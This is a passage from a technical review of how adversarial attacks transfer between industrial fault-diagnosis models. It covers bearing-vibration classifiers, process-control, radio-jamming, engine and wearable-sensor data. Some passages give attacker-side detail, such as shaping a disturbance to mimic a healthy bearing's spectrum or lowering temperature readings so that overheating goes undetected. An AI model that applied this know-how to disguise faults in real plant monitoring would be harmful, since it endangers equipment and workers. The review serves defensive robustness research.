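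Their tables give the target's F1 score after the attack, so a low score means strong transfer. For each bearing state, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the signals that the model correctly assigns to that state, $FP$ those it wrongly assigns to it, and $FN$ those it misses. The reported figure is the average over the four states.

| Data and scenario | Attack | Source | Target | F1 score left |
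|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, random | PGD | LSTM-FCN | GRU-FCN | 0.09 |
| CWRU, random | PGD | LSTM-FCN | WDCNN | 0.96 |
| CWRU, targeted | PGD | WDCNN | Each of the other five | Above 0.99 |
| CWRU, targeted | FITA | WDCNN | Each of the other five | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| DU, random | PGD | LSTM-FCN | GRU-FCN | 0.00 |
| DU, random | FITA | LSTM-FCN | GRU-FCN | 0.34 |

The first two rows use the same attack, source, data and budget, and differ only in the target. The attack was far more effective against GRU-FCN than against WDCNN, so an engineer who had tested only one of them would have misjudged how well attacks transfer.

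Targeted attacks transferred less well, as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* also reports for images. Across the 30 pairs on CWRU, the average F1 score after PGD attacks was 0.66 in the random scenario and 0.90 in the targeted one. The targeted scores may still overstate the attacker's success, because the F1 score falls whenever the target model gives a wrong answer, even if it isn't the one the attacker chose.

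### Targets that share part of the source's design

In both datasets, attacks transfer most strongly between LSTM-FCN and GRU-FCN. PGD attacks in the random scenario reduce scores to 0.09 in one direction and 0.13 in the other on CWRU, and to 0.00 in both directions on DU. Both networks have a convolutional branch, and an attack that works through that branch would probably affect both.

*RES-HD* helps test this explanation because some of its target models contain a copy of the source's design and others don't. The researchers built all their attacks on a WDCNN, using FGSM and three related methods, and transferred them to eight neural networks and one model of a different kind. They treated CWRU recordings from two sensors, one at the drive end of the motor and one at the fan end, as separate datasets. For each target, they divided the accuracy on unaltered signals by the accuracy on attacked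 ones, then averaged this ratio over the four attacks and six sizes of training set. A ratio of 1 means the attack had no effect.

| Target | What it shares with the source | Ratio, drive end | Ratio, fan end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGRU | A complete WDCNN branch | 2.77 | 2.52 |
| CLSTM | A complete WDCNN branch | 2.52 | 2.69 |
| CRNN | A complete WDCNN branch | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| SCLSTM, SCGRU and SCRNN | One wide convolutional layer | 1.54 to 1.59 | 1.42 to 1.69 |
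| LSTM | No convolutional layers | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| GRU | No convolutional layers | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Hyperdimensional computing | Not a neural network of this kind | 1.24 | 1.30 |

For a model that was 95% accurate on unaltered signals, a ratio of 2.77 would mean its accuracy fell to about 34%. At a ratio of 1.42 it would fall to about 67%, and at 1.24 to about 77%.

*RES-HD* attributes the pattern to convolutional layers in general, arguing that attacks from a convolutional source deceive targets that have such layers. The results in the middle of the table suggest a narrower explanation, that the target must contain a complete WDCNN branch to be badly affected. The large losses occurred only in the three networks that have one. The three simplified hybrids also start with a wide convolutional layer, yet on the drive-end data they did almost as well as the plain LSTM.

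These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, but the two studies used different recurrent designs and window lengths. In *RES-HD*, attacks from a WDCNN affect the recurrent networks less than the other neural networks. In Lee and colleagues' random scenario on CWRU, PGD attacks from a WDCNN hurt the two recurrent designs most, leaving scores of 0.58 and 0.51. Those two designs are hybrids with convolutional branches, while the LSTM and GRU in *RES-HD* are purely recurrent. *RES-HD* also gives its models 100 readings at a time, or about 8 milliseconds, while Lee and colleagues use windows of 2,048 readings.

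Hyperdimensional computing, the method that *RES-HD* proposes, turns each signal into a list of about 10,000 numbers using fixed random weights. It adds up the lists for each fault type and assigns a new signal to the type whose total it most resembles. Its low ratio doesn't show that it is hard to fool, because every attack came from a WDCNN. An attacker who used a hyperdimensional model as the source might do much better.

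The ratio also doesn't show how accurate each model was before the attack. Some training sets contained only 240 samples, and a weak model has less accuracy to lose. The ranking also changed with the amount of training data. Of the six methods plotted, SCRNN resisted the attacks best with the smallest training sets and worst with the largest.

### Resistance that depends on the source

Lee and colleagues found WDCNN the hardest target. In the random scenario, it still scored 0.82 to 0.96 on CWRU and 0.90 to 1.00 on DU under PGD. Kim and colleagues, who tested five similar designs with the same budget, also found that PGD had little effect on WDCNN. It reduced accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points on CWRU and by at most 7 points on data from their own rig.

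This could mean that the wide filters average out small disturbances, but WDCNN is not robust in general. When Kim and colleagues ran PGD directly on a WDCNN, its loss rose quickly and it misclassified the signal. WDCNN therefore resists transferred attacks at least partly because it differs from the other networks, and an attacker who guessed its design would not face the same resistance.

Transfer also differs by direction. On DU, PGD attacks from WDCNN reduced CNN1D's score to 0.57, while attacks from CNN1D left WDCNN at 0.94. The angle between two gradients is the same whichever model is the source, so gradient alignment at the original signal can't explain the difference. It could come from how sensitive each target is, or from the different paths the two attacks take. An engineer therefore can't infer much about transfer in one direction from a test in the other.

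### Is it transfer or sensitivity to noise?

A target might fail under a transferred attack because the attack exploits something it shares with the source, or because any disturbance of that size confuses it. Researchers can tell these apart by adding random noise of the same size and comparing the results, as Szegedy and colleagues did for handwritten digits. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report such a control. Lee and colleagues also leave out the scores on unaltered signals, so readers can't tell exactly how much damage each attack did.

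The MLP's reported scores hardly depend on the attack's source. In the random scenario, its 20 scores on each dataset, from five sources and four older attacks, all lie between 0.80 and 0.85 on CWRU and between 0.75 and 0.79 on DU. If the attacks were exploiting shared weaknesses, the scores should vary with the source, as they do for GRU-FCN, whose scores range from 0.00 to 0.96 on DU under PGD alone. The MLP was probably either sensitive to any disturbance of this size or already making many of these errors on unaltered signals.

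LSTM-FCN shows a similar pattern on CWRU. PGD attacks built on three quite different networks, the MLP, TCN and WDCNN, left it with almost identical scores of 0.59, 0.58 and 0.58. Some of the apparent transfer on CWRU may therefore be sensitivity to noise.

Noise alone can't explain the strongest results. A model so overwhelmed by noise that it called every signal "normal" would still be right about the signals that really were normal. If the four states were equally common, its F1 score would be 0.4 for the normal state and 0 for the others, an average of 0.1. GRU-FCN's score of 0.09 on CWRU is close to that, so this kind of collapse could produce it. But its score of 0.00 on DU requires it to be wrong about practically every signal in every state, so the attack must have been pushing signals away from their correct state specifically.

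DU also partly substitutes for the missing control. PGD disturbances built on the TCN reduced LSTM-FCN to 0.18, while those built on the MLP with the same budget left it at 0.97. This is good evidence of transfer from the TCN, because it shows that LSTM-FCN isn't sensitive to just any disturbance of that size.

### Why imitating a spectrum carries across models

PGD changes the features of the signal that the source model is sensitive to. FITA, the attack Lee and colleagues propose, is also designed to make the signal resemble a different bearing state in a way that doesn't depend on the source model.

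A vibration signal can be described by its spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency in it. Lee and colleagues first average the spectra of all the signals in each state, which gives one typical spectrum per state. In their CWRU data, healthy bearings have peaks at about 4.2 and 8.4 kHz. They then choose the disturbance $\delta$ that maximises

$$L\big(g(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \beta\,\max\Big(\lVert F(x+\delta)-\phi_y\rVert^2 - \lVert F(x+\delta)-\phi_c\rVert^2 + \xi,\; 0\Big)$$

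The first term is the source model's loss, as in PGD. In the second term, $F$ is the signal's spectrum, $\phi_y$ is the typical spectrum of its true state and $\phi_c$ is that of another state. This term grows as $F$ moves away from $\phi_y$ and towards $\phi_c$. $\beta$ weights this term, and $\xi$ is a small fixed margin.

When Lee and colleagues used PGD or FGSM to make an inner-race fault look normal, the source model misclassified it as normal, but the signal's spectrum didn't develop the two peaks of a healthy bearing, which did appear when they used FITA. An accurate diagnosis model has to rely on something that distinguishes the states, and in rotating machines much of that information is in the frequencies. Changing them is therefore likely to affect any accurate model, whatever its design.

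Tramèr and colleagues shift inputs along the difference between two class averages. This attack is similar but uses average spectra, which differ between states even though the average waveforms are all close to zero.

A small change to each reading can also make a large change to a spectrum. If an attacker adds a pure tone of height 0.1 to a window of 2,048 readings, the entire effect falls on one frequency and raises that frequency's entry in the spectrum by about 100. Random changes of ±0.1 typically alter each entry by about 4.5.

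The choice of source model mostly has little effect on FITA's results, as expected if FITA works through the data more than through the source model. In the targeted scenario on CWRU, FITA attacks from the MLP, TCN, WDCNN and CNN1D left GRU-FCN with scores between 0.59 and 0.68. PGD attacks from the same four sources left it with scores between 0.71 and 1.00. It is therefore unclear whether FITA needs a source model at all. Lee and colleagues found that the targets' scores fell gradually as they increased $\beta$, but don't report a version that uses the spectra alone.

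### Where the frequency-based attacks fall short

Lee and colleagues report that FITA's average performance drop was about 13 percentage points larger than that of existing methods on CWRU and about 19 on DU. Those methods include TIM, which barely affected most targets on DU. A comparison with PGD alone gives a more mixed picture. These are the averages over all 30 pairs in their tables:

| Data and scenario | Average F1 score after PGD | Average F1 score after FITA |
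|---|---|---|
| CWRU, random | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| CWRU, targeted | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| DU, random | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| DU, targeted | 0.74 | 0.57 |

FITA is clearly better when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In the random scenario, it has a small advantage on CWRU and none on DU, where it did worse than PGD in 12 of the 30 pairs. For example, when the attack was transferred from LSTM-FCN to GRU-FCN, the target scored 0.34 under FITA and 0.00 under PGD. In all 12 pairs, PGD had already reduced the target's score below 0.6. FITA helps most when the two models have little in common. When they are as alike as in these pairs, the source's gradient is an excellent guide, and FITA uses part of its budget to change the spectrum instead.

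WDCNN resisted even FITA on CWRU, scoring 0.97 or higher in the targeted scenario. It may rely on features that an average spectrum doesn't capture. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* lists the crest factor among several features besides frequency that matter in diagnosis. The crest factor compares a signal's highest peaks with its overall level, so it picks up the sharp knocks of a damaged bearing. An attack could imitate the frequencies of a healthy bearing and leave those knocks in place. On DU, however, the same attack reduced WDCNN's scores to between 0.69 and 0.81, so its resistance depends on the data.

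Kim and colleagues use a related attack, the spectrogram-aware ensemble method (SAEM). A spectrogram divides the signal into short overlapping windows and calculates a spectrum for each, so it also shows when each frequency occurs. SAEM raises the source model's loss and also changes the signal's spectrogram. It uses two window lengths, 128 and 1,024 readings, because shorter windows show timing more precisely but frequency less precisely.

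On CWRU, SAEM reduced the targets' accuracy by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 22 for PGD, 24 for FGSM and 29 for NIA, an attack developed for speech classifiers. SAEM's advantage was much smaller on the researchers' own rig, where it reduced accuracy by 38 points, compared with 33 for NIA and 32 for PGD. Most of SAEM's benefit comes from using a spectrogram at all. With WDCNN as the source, single windows of 128 to 1,024 readings reduced accuracy by an average of 41 to 42 points, and the best pair of windows reduced it by 43.

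There are two reasons for some caution about these figures. Kim and colleagues chose the pair of window lengths by testing different choices against the target models, on the same CWRU data they then used for the comparison. An attacker who has never seen the target can't do that, although the small differences between window lengths suggest it mattered little here. Their results for TIFGSM, a smoothing attack from image recognition, are odd. On CWRU they match PGD's to two decimal places in all 20 pairs, but on the rig data TIFGSM was far weaker, at 8 points against PGD's 32.

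The paper also describes its main measure both as the drop in accuracy and as the share of attacked signals that the target gets wrong. These are equal only if the target makes no errors on unaltered signals.

### More steps can weaken an attack

Running PGD for more steps fools the source model more convincingly, but Kim and colleagues found that for some pairs of bearing models, it also did less damage to the target. They attribute this to overfitting. With each step, the disturbance adapts further to the details of the source model, including details that no other model shares.

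In the researchers' tests, ten-step PGD sometimes transferred better than FGSM and sometimes worse. FGSM lowered the target's accuracy by 39 points when transferred from CNN to TCN on CWRU, while PGD lowered it by only 18. For the same two designs on the researchers' own rig, PGD lowered accuracy by 58 points and FGSM by 42. SAEM improved with more steps, presumably because the spectrogram term keeps the disturbance tied to features of the data.

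The strongest white-box attack does not always transfer best. If a plant tests its model by running PGD to convergence on a surrogate and finds little transfer, a cruder attack on the same surrogate might still transfer.

### Process data and radio signals

Some black-box attacks don't involve transfer. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) describes an attack that alters a single variable in each sample of process data. It needs no source model because it tries changes to one variable after another and checks the target's output until the classification changes.

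Zhuo and colleagues used data from the Tennessee Eastman simulation to attack samples that a deep network had classified correctly. Changing one variable by 10% of its value fooled the network on 36.5% of these samples, and a 20% change fooled it on 62.6%. The network was 75.8% accurate on unaltered data, so the larger change would have reduced its accuracy to about 28%. In one example, a 10% change to one variable made the network report fault 6 as fault 17 with almost complete confidence.

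The attack succeeded most often on faults that were hard for the network to classify even without an attack. Samples of these faults lie close to a decision boundary, so a small change can move them across it. For fault 4, changing any one of about 31 variables could make the network classify an average sample as fault 11. If two faults are hard to tell apart because the process behaves similarly in both, other models probably also have boundaries near these samples, and the same changes might cause them to make the same errors.

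Zhuo and colleagues attacked three models separately: a deep network, a support vector machine (which separates classes with the widest possible margin) and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They don't report whether a sample altered for one model also fooled another. Their success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can see the target's answers and so has less need for transfer.

*CITADEL*, the radio-jamming detector, is the clearest case of transfer failing even though the attacker has similar data. The researchers trained surrogates on data from the same distribution as the target's and ran PGD for 50 steps on each, keeping the disturbances physically realisable. For most types of jamming, no examples evaded the detector at any budget. Only one type had an evasion rate above 1%, reaching 1.95% at a budget of 0.10 when the researchers attacked several surrogates at once. It was also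 the hardest type to detect without an attack. None of the 112 combinations they tried succeeded against the system's second stage alone, which identifies the type of jamming.

The paper's explanation is that the first stage classifies jammed signals with a wide margin, so the nearest adversarial examples lie outside every budget the paper tested. That would protect against any attack within those budgets, including transfer attacks. But Square Attack, which searches using only the target's outputs, evaded the detector more often than white-box gradient attacks, so the gradients were evidently a poor guide to the detector's weak points. The near-zero transfer rate for PGD is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out transfer of disturbances found by other methods.

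### An attacker with the plant's own data

In all the transfer experiments in this section, the attacker has data from the same source as the target's. *RES-HD* states that its attacker has both the training and test data. Kim and colleagues assume the attacker can use a public dataset, and in their CWRU tests they train the target on that same dataset. FITA needs labelled signals from every bearing state to calculate the typical spectra. *CITADEL* trains its surrogates on data with the same distribution as the target's.

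This assumption is common outside industry too. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) notes that in most earlier work, the source and target are trained on the same data and differ only in design. *GENADA* (2026), which proposes a fast attack on time-series classifiers, recommends giving the surrogate the target's training set and, ideally, a similar architecture and settings.

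The data can cover a very narrow range of conditions. For the DU experiments, Lee and colleagues used recordings from one of the rig's three bearings, at one speed and one load, and kept the middle three minutes of a five-minute run. All six networks could have learned any quirk of the rig during those minutes, so we can't tell from the results whether an attack exploited such a quirk or the physics of a damaged bearing.

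In a real plant, the attacker in these experiments would most likely be an employee, a contractor who maintains the monitoring system, or an intruder who has copied the plant's stored sensor records. They would need to know which records show which fault. Faults are rare in a well-run plant, so even its owner may have few labelled examples. The bearing results are a serious warning about attackers with this data and knowledge, particularly if the plant uses a well-known network design. Such an attacker might achieve more than these results show, since FITA and SAEM both revealed weaknesses that PGD had missed in the same models.

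The papers are also only partly independent of one another. All four people who wrote the FITA paper also co-wrote the SAEM paper, and both papers use CWRU and recordings from a three-bearing rig with the same settings. *RES-HD* comes from a different group but also relies on CWRU. Its data included recordings from two sensors on the same motor, so an attack built on one sensor's recordings could have been tried on the other's, but the paper reports results only within each set.

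## Do attacks transfer between different machines and plants?

No published experiment appears to have built an attack on a model of one physical machine or plant and used it against a model of another. None appears to have tested transfer between different loads or sensor positions on a real machine either, although suitable recordings exist. The CWRU dataset covers four motor loads, and Lee and colleagues had data from two bearing rigs. The most direct industrial evidence comes from a simulated aircraft engine, and the rest comes from network traffic, wearable sensors and photographs.

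### Simulated engines under different conditions

Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023), in *DODEM*, attacked models that predict the remaining life of an engine. They used C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation that records 21 sensors and three operating settings as engines wear out. It comes in four sets:

| Set | Operating conditions | Fault conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 |
| FD002 | 6 | 1 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 |
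| FD004 | 6 | 2 |

The researchers trained one convolutional network on each of the four data sets and used each network to alter the test data of all four, which gave 16 combinations. For each set, the targets were seven recurrent and hybrid networks trained on that set. The researchers measured the damage by the targets' average root mean square error, roughly the typical error in the predicted number of engine cycles left.

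Contrary to expectations, source models trained on a different dataset from the target's sometimes did more damage than those trained on the same one. On FD002, attacks from the source trained on FD001 produced an error of 79.9, compared with 46.7 for the source trained on FD002. On FD004, the sources trained on FD001 and FD003 also did more damage than the one trained on FD004. Keeping the training data secret would therefore not have protected these targets.

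This is still far from a test of transfer between plants. All four sets come from one simulator with the same sensors, so only the operating and fault conditions change. The attacker also lacks only the target's training data and has access to its live readings, because the source network alters them directly.

Gungor and colleagues report no comparison with random noise. Sensitivity to noise can't fully explain the results, since attacks from both sources had the same perturbation budget and those from one did far more damage. The shape of the disturbance might matter. The sources whose attacks worked unexpectedly well were trained on only one operating condition, and their targets on six. On unfamiliar data, attacks from such a source might shift each sensor's readings in one direction for the whole window, and a constant offset like this could cause larger errors in a life-prediction model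 than alternating changes would. Adding constant offsets in random directions would test this.

Chance may also have affected the results, because each set had only one source network. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), researchers trained 102 image classifiers of the same design on the same data and used two of them as sources of attacks on the other 100. Attacks from one source transferred noticeably better than attacks from the other, although the two sources differed only in their random starting weights.

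Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, found the opposite pattern. They tested whether five kinds of attack transferred between two convolutional networks, one with nine convolutional layers and one with fifteen. When both networks were trained on the same dataset, most attacks failed, but a few succeeded against the target 63% to 100% of the time. When the datasets differed, success rates were close to zero, even if the two networks had the same design.

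However, the datasets differed in task as well as origin. One is used to detect malware traffic from nine internet-connected devices, and another to detect web domain names generated by malware. Two plants that both diagnose pump faults have much more in common, so the near-zero rates probably understate what an attacker could achieve between them.

### The same disturbance on a different machine

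An attacker can take an attack to another machine by copying a finished disturbance, or by feeding the new machine's signal into the old source model to compute a new disturbance, as Gungor and colleagues did. The result of either method depends on whether the signal values have the same physical meaning on both machines.

Take a window of $N$ vibration readings, recorded at $f_s$ readings a second. Its spectrum has separate entries, called bins, and bin $k$ corresponds to the frequency

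$$f = \frac{k\,f_s}{N}$$

The two bearing datasets use the same window length but different sampling rates and shaft speeds:

| | CWRU at 48,000 readings a second and 1,797 rpm | DU at 10,000 readings a second and 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of bin 180 in a 2,048-reading window | 4,219 Hz | 879 Hz |
| Highest frequency in the recording | 24,000 Hz | 5,000 Hz |
| Outer-race fault at 3.585 times shaft speed | 107 Hz | 54 Hz |
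| Readings between one knock and the next | 447 | 186 |

In the CWRU data, healthy bearings have their first peak at bin 180, which is about 4.2 kHz. An attacker might therefore strengthen that bin to make a faulty bearing look healthy. Adding the same numbers to a DU signal would produce a tone at 879 Hz, which has no particular connection with a healthy bearing. The second healthy peak, at about 8.4 kHz, is above the highest frequency the DU recordings can contain.

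The last two rows concern the knocks that a damaged outer race produces as the rolling elements pass over it. Even with the same bearing on both rigs, as the table assumes, a disturbance designed to mask knocks 447 readings apart would miss most of the knocks in a signal where they come every 186 readings. A different bearing would also change the factor of 3.585, which depends on the bearing's dimensions.

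An attacker who knows the sampling rates and shaft speeds of two machines can convert a disturbance from one to the other, but no single conversion matches every frequency. The fault frequency changes with shaft speed, while the resonances of the frame and sensor mount do not. Slowing a CWRU disturbance to match 900 rpm correctly lowers the fault frequency from 107 to 54 Hz, but it would also move a feature at 4.2 kHz to 2.1 kHz, where the second rig may have none.

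Changing the load on one machine is a much milder shift. CWRU's motor slows from 1,797 rpm with no load to about 1,730 rpm at 3 horsepower, which lowers the fault frequency by only 4 Hz, much less than the 23 Hz between bins. The signal can still change in other ways. *Adversarial adaptive 1-D convolutional neural networks for bearing fault diagnosis* (2018) notes that the distribution of vibration data shifts with motor load even though the fault categories stay the same. Attacks should transfer more easily between loads than between rigs, but this prediction needs testing.

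Process data raise similar problems. Suppose a temperature varies between 100 and 300 °C at one plant and between 180 and 220 °C at another, and each plant scales its own range from −1 to 1. A scaled change of 0.1 is 10 °C at the first plant and 2 °C at the second. If an attacker transfers an attack from the first plant to the second and keeps the scaled change, the physical change is a fifth as large. Keeping the physical change at 10 °C requires a scaled change of 0.5.

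The order of the inputs matters even more. If column 7 is a reactor pressure at one plant and a tank level at the other, the attack changes the wrong quantity. In the earlier example of two linear models with 100 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, suppose half the weights are positive and the attacker has a perfect copy of the target but lists its inputs in a random order. Only about half the signs would match, so the attack would have no effect on average. Units can also reverse an attack. If one plant records a valve as percent open and the other as percent closed, a change that misleads the first model could raise the second model's confidence in the right answer.

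Control settings can alter which readings reveal a fault. If a heat exchanger slowly clogs at one plant and the controller holds the outlet temperature steady by opening a valve further, the fault shows mainly in the valve position. At a second plant with identical equipment but a slower controller, the temperature drifts and the valve moves less. A source model trained at the first plant would rely on the valve position, so attacks built using that model would mainly alter that reading. A target model trained at the second plant might give that reading little weight.

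### Wearable sensors across people and positions

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, removed most of these format differences before testing transfer. They used three datasets of acceleration readings from people walking, sitting, climbing stairs and doing other activities. All three had 50 readings a second, and they cut the readings into windows of 128 and scaled them to between −1 and 1.

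Their success score is the share of all altered windows that the target gets wrong. It includes errors the target would have made anyway, so it isn't the transfer rate.

In one experiment, they divided the people in each collection into two groups and trained a convolutional network on each group. Transferring an attack between these networks is somewhat like transferring it between machines of the same model, which do the same job with individual differences. Untargeted attacks transferred well in two collections, UCI and MHEALTH, but less well in the third, DL, which seven people recorded during their daily routines. Targeted attacks failed in all three.

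The researchers also trained networks on sensors worn at different places on the body, which is the closest available test to moving a vibration sensor:

| Source and target positions | Source's accuracy on the target position's data | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest to left ankle | 12.20% | 0% to 40% | Almost 0% |
| Right wrist to chest | 18.69% | Up to more than 90% | Up to 80% |
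| Left ankle to right wrist | 22.06% | Up to 98% | 0% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the differences to distance, since the wrist and chest are closer together than the other pairs. This explanation fits the targeted results but not the untargeted ones, because attacks from the ankle fooled the wrist model at least as often as attacks from the wrist fooled the chest model.

The researchers must have altered the target position's own readings, as an attacker with access to the target's sensor would. The ankle model gets 81% of unaltered chest readings wrong, so a chest-to-ankle success score near zero would be impossible if the altered windows were chest readings. This suggests that these high scores did not arise from giving the target readings from the wrong part of the body.

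The perturbation budgets are a bigger concern. They run from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, and at 0.9 the attacker can move every reading by 45% of the full range. There is no random-noise control, so some of the highest scores may reflect sensitivity to noise. The experiments between collections show how much the budget matters:

| Budget | UCI to MHEALTH, FGSM | UCI to MHEALTH, iterative FGSM | DL to UCI, FGSM | DL to UCI, iterative FGSM |
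|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.19% | 11.80% | 7.08% |
| 0.25 | 0.85% | 0.62% | 27.88% | 13.75% |
| 0.5 | 11.96% | 8.03% | 51.20% | 33.43% |
| 0.9 | 36.15% | 25.78% | 82.52% | 55.09% |

At 0.1, the budget that Lee and colleagues used on bearings, transfer from UCI to MHEALTH is negligible. The DL-to-UCI scores are higher, partly because they include the target's ordinary error. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest disturbance that fools the source, scored between 5% and 6% against the UCI model at every budget. Such small disturbances probably had little effect on the target. If so, FGSM added only about six percentage points to its ordinary error at a budget of 0.1.

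Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that transfer between collections was very low throughout. This fairly describes targeted attacks, which reached at most about 12%, and untargeted attacks from UCI to MHEALTH at small budgets, but it is hard to reconcile with a score of 82.52%.

For a plant, the most useful result is the variation between sensor positions. A different position may block an attack or hardly affect it, and nobody could have predicted which from the source's accuracy alone. The percentages don't carry over to industry, because human movement is much slower than bearing vibration and an attacker on a real plant would have to work out the sampling rate, window and scaling, which these researchers matched in advance.

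### Disturbances trained on unrelated images

Image models allow a more extreme test, because the source and target can be trained on completely different subjects. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators, networks that turn any image into an adversarial version of it. During training, a fixed source model classifies each image before and after the generator alters it, and the generator's weights are adjusted to widen the gap between the two outputs. Once trained, the generator can alter new images without further gradients.

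The researchers report success rates of up to about 99% against classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using generators trained only on paintings, cartoons or medical images. But in most of the tests, the source model was itself trained on ImageNet, so the attacker had a model that someone else had trained on those photographs, though not the photographs themselves. The industrial equivalent is an attacker who has obtained a model trained on the plant's data but has no recordings from the plant.

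In a harder test, the source was ChexNet, which classifies chest X-rays. The budget was 10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or about 4% of the range. These are the shares of photographs for which the target changed its answer:

| Disturbance | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
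| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

All the generators did better than noise, so some weaknesses carry over between very different kinds of image, but the effect is much smaller than the headline figure. When both the source model and the generator's training images were medical, the attack beat noise by only about four points on ResNet-50. The advantage grew with larger budgets. At a budget of 32, the X-ray generator changed VGG-19's answer 88% of the time, compared with 61% for noise.

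Later work confirms that image attacks can transfer between models trained on different kinds of image. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) created attacks using source models trained to reconstruct unlabelled images. These attacks fooled ImageNet classifiers, and worked best when the source models were trained on paintings. *FACL-Attack* (2024) trained an attack generator on ImageNet and used it against models for other kinds of image, where it outperformed earlier methods on most tests.

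*Energy Attack* (2021) offers a possible reason. It found that small square patches cut from adversarial disturbances had a similar structure even when they came from models trained on different datasets. Image classifiers are probably sensitive to similar small edges and textures, which look much the same in a painting and a photograph.

Vibration signals don't have this common format, because the same pattern of readings represents a different frequency on each bearing rig. The image results are therefore most relevant to visual inspection, where cameras at different factories may photograph similar surfaces in similar ways. For other sensors, they show that transfer between very different data is possible, but not that it is likely.

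### How much industrial data vary between sites

There is far more research on whether diagnosis models themselves work on other machines. In that research, "transfer learning" means adapting a model to a new machine and "domain-adversarial" refers to a training method, so neither term implies an attack.

This research consistently finds that data differ from one machine to another. *Domain Adaptive Transfer Learning for Fault Diagnosis* (2019) warns that even a carefully trained model is likely to perform worse on a newly deployed machine in the same fleet, because the environment and operating conditions differ. According to *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026), vibration data often differ between bearings of the same type because of manufacturing tolerances, installation and surroundings.

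Whole plants can differ in more basic ways. *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026) studied cyberattack detectors for a natural gas control system and a water storage system. Each detector was trained on one system and had to detect a different kind of cyberattack on the other. The best of the five standard methods it tested, a neural network, had an average accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two possible answers.

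Wang's method, which adapts the detector using unlabelled data from the new plant, reached 84.3% accuracy overall. It scored 86.0% from gas to water and 82.5% from water to gas, and all five standard methods were also more accurate from gas to water. The low scores don't reflect only the difference between plants, because the type of cyberattack changed too.

Wang tested no adversarial examples, but the setup shows why an attack on one plant might have no obvious equivalent at another. The two systems may have different sensors, protocols and numbers of inputs. To compare them, Wang compresses each plant's data separately into the same small number of combined values. The same value might mostly reflect pressure at the gas plant but water level at the other. An attacker who found a damaging change in the compressed values would still have to turn it into changes to real messages, which would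 differ between plants.

Some industries have more uniform data. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI* (2020), the attacker is a customer who tampers with their own electricity meter to avoid detection. They have neither the utility's model nor its training data, but they can train a source model on a historical or public dataset. This is plausible because many meters record the same quantity, electricity consumption. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) makes a stronger assumption, that the attacker's historical data have the same features and distribution as the training data of the target, a model that forecasts electricity demand.

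An attacker can also use adaptation methods to build a better source model. The method in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* combines labelled recordings from one bearing with normal recordings from another. One part of the network is trained to identify which bearing a signal came from, while the part that extracts features is trained to prevent this, which should leave only features that both bearings share. The method is meant to help defenders detect faults on a machine that has never failed, but an attacker with a few recordings of the plant's normal operation could train a source model in the same way. They would not need labelled faults from the target, which are the hardest data to get.

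### Does a model that works badly elsewhere make a poor source?

If the answer were yes, an engineer could run a model from another site on the plant's data and take poor accuracy as a sign that attacks built on that model were unlikely to work.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh's results partly support this. Across the kinds of transfer they tested, targeted attacks succeeded more often where the target was more accurate on the source's test data. They explain this with Ilyas and colleagues' theory of fragile features.

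Their untargeted results suggest the opposite. The wrist model was only 18.69% accurate on chest data, about twice the accuracy of guessing among 11 activities, but its strongest untargeted attacks on the chest model succeeded more than 90% of the time. The ankle model was 22.06% accurate on wrist data, and its untargeted attacks succeeded up to 98% of the time. The large disturbances allowed may explain some of this success, but the wrist model's targeted attacks also reached 80%, and an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the chosen label so often.

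The engine experiment adds weaker evidence. Gungor and colleagues don't report how accurate the FD001 model was on FD002, but a network trained on one operating condition would probably predict poorly on six. The FD001 model was still the more damaging source of attacks.

A model that is useless for detecting faults at a plant can still be a good source of attacks on that plant's own model. Suppose plant A's model reports overheating when the average of ten temperature readings exceeds 80 °C. Plant B normally runs at 90 °C, and its model reports overheating when the average exceeds 100 °C. Plant A's model would classify every signal from plant B as a fault. But the two models differ only in their thresholds, so their gradients point in the same direction.

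If plant B overheats to an average of 102 °C, an attacker can correctly infer from plant A's model that lowering every reading will hide the problem. Lowering each one by 3 °C brings the average to 99 °C, which plant B's model classifies as normal. Plant A's model still classifies the readings as a fault, because 99 °C is far above 80 °C. The attack would not count towards the transfer rate, because it succeeds on the target but not on the source.

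Good accuracy isn't a reliable guide either, since Tramèr and colleagues' two models of altered digits were both accurate but didn't share attacks.

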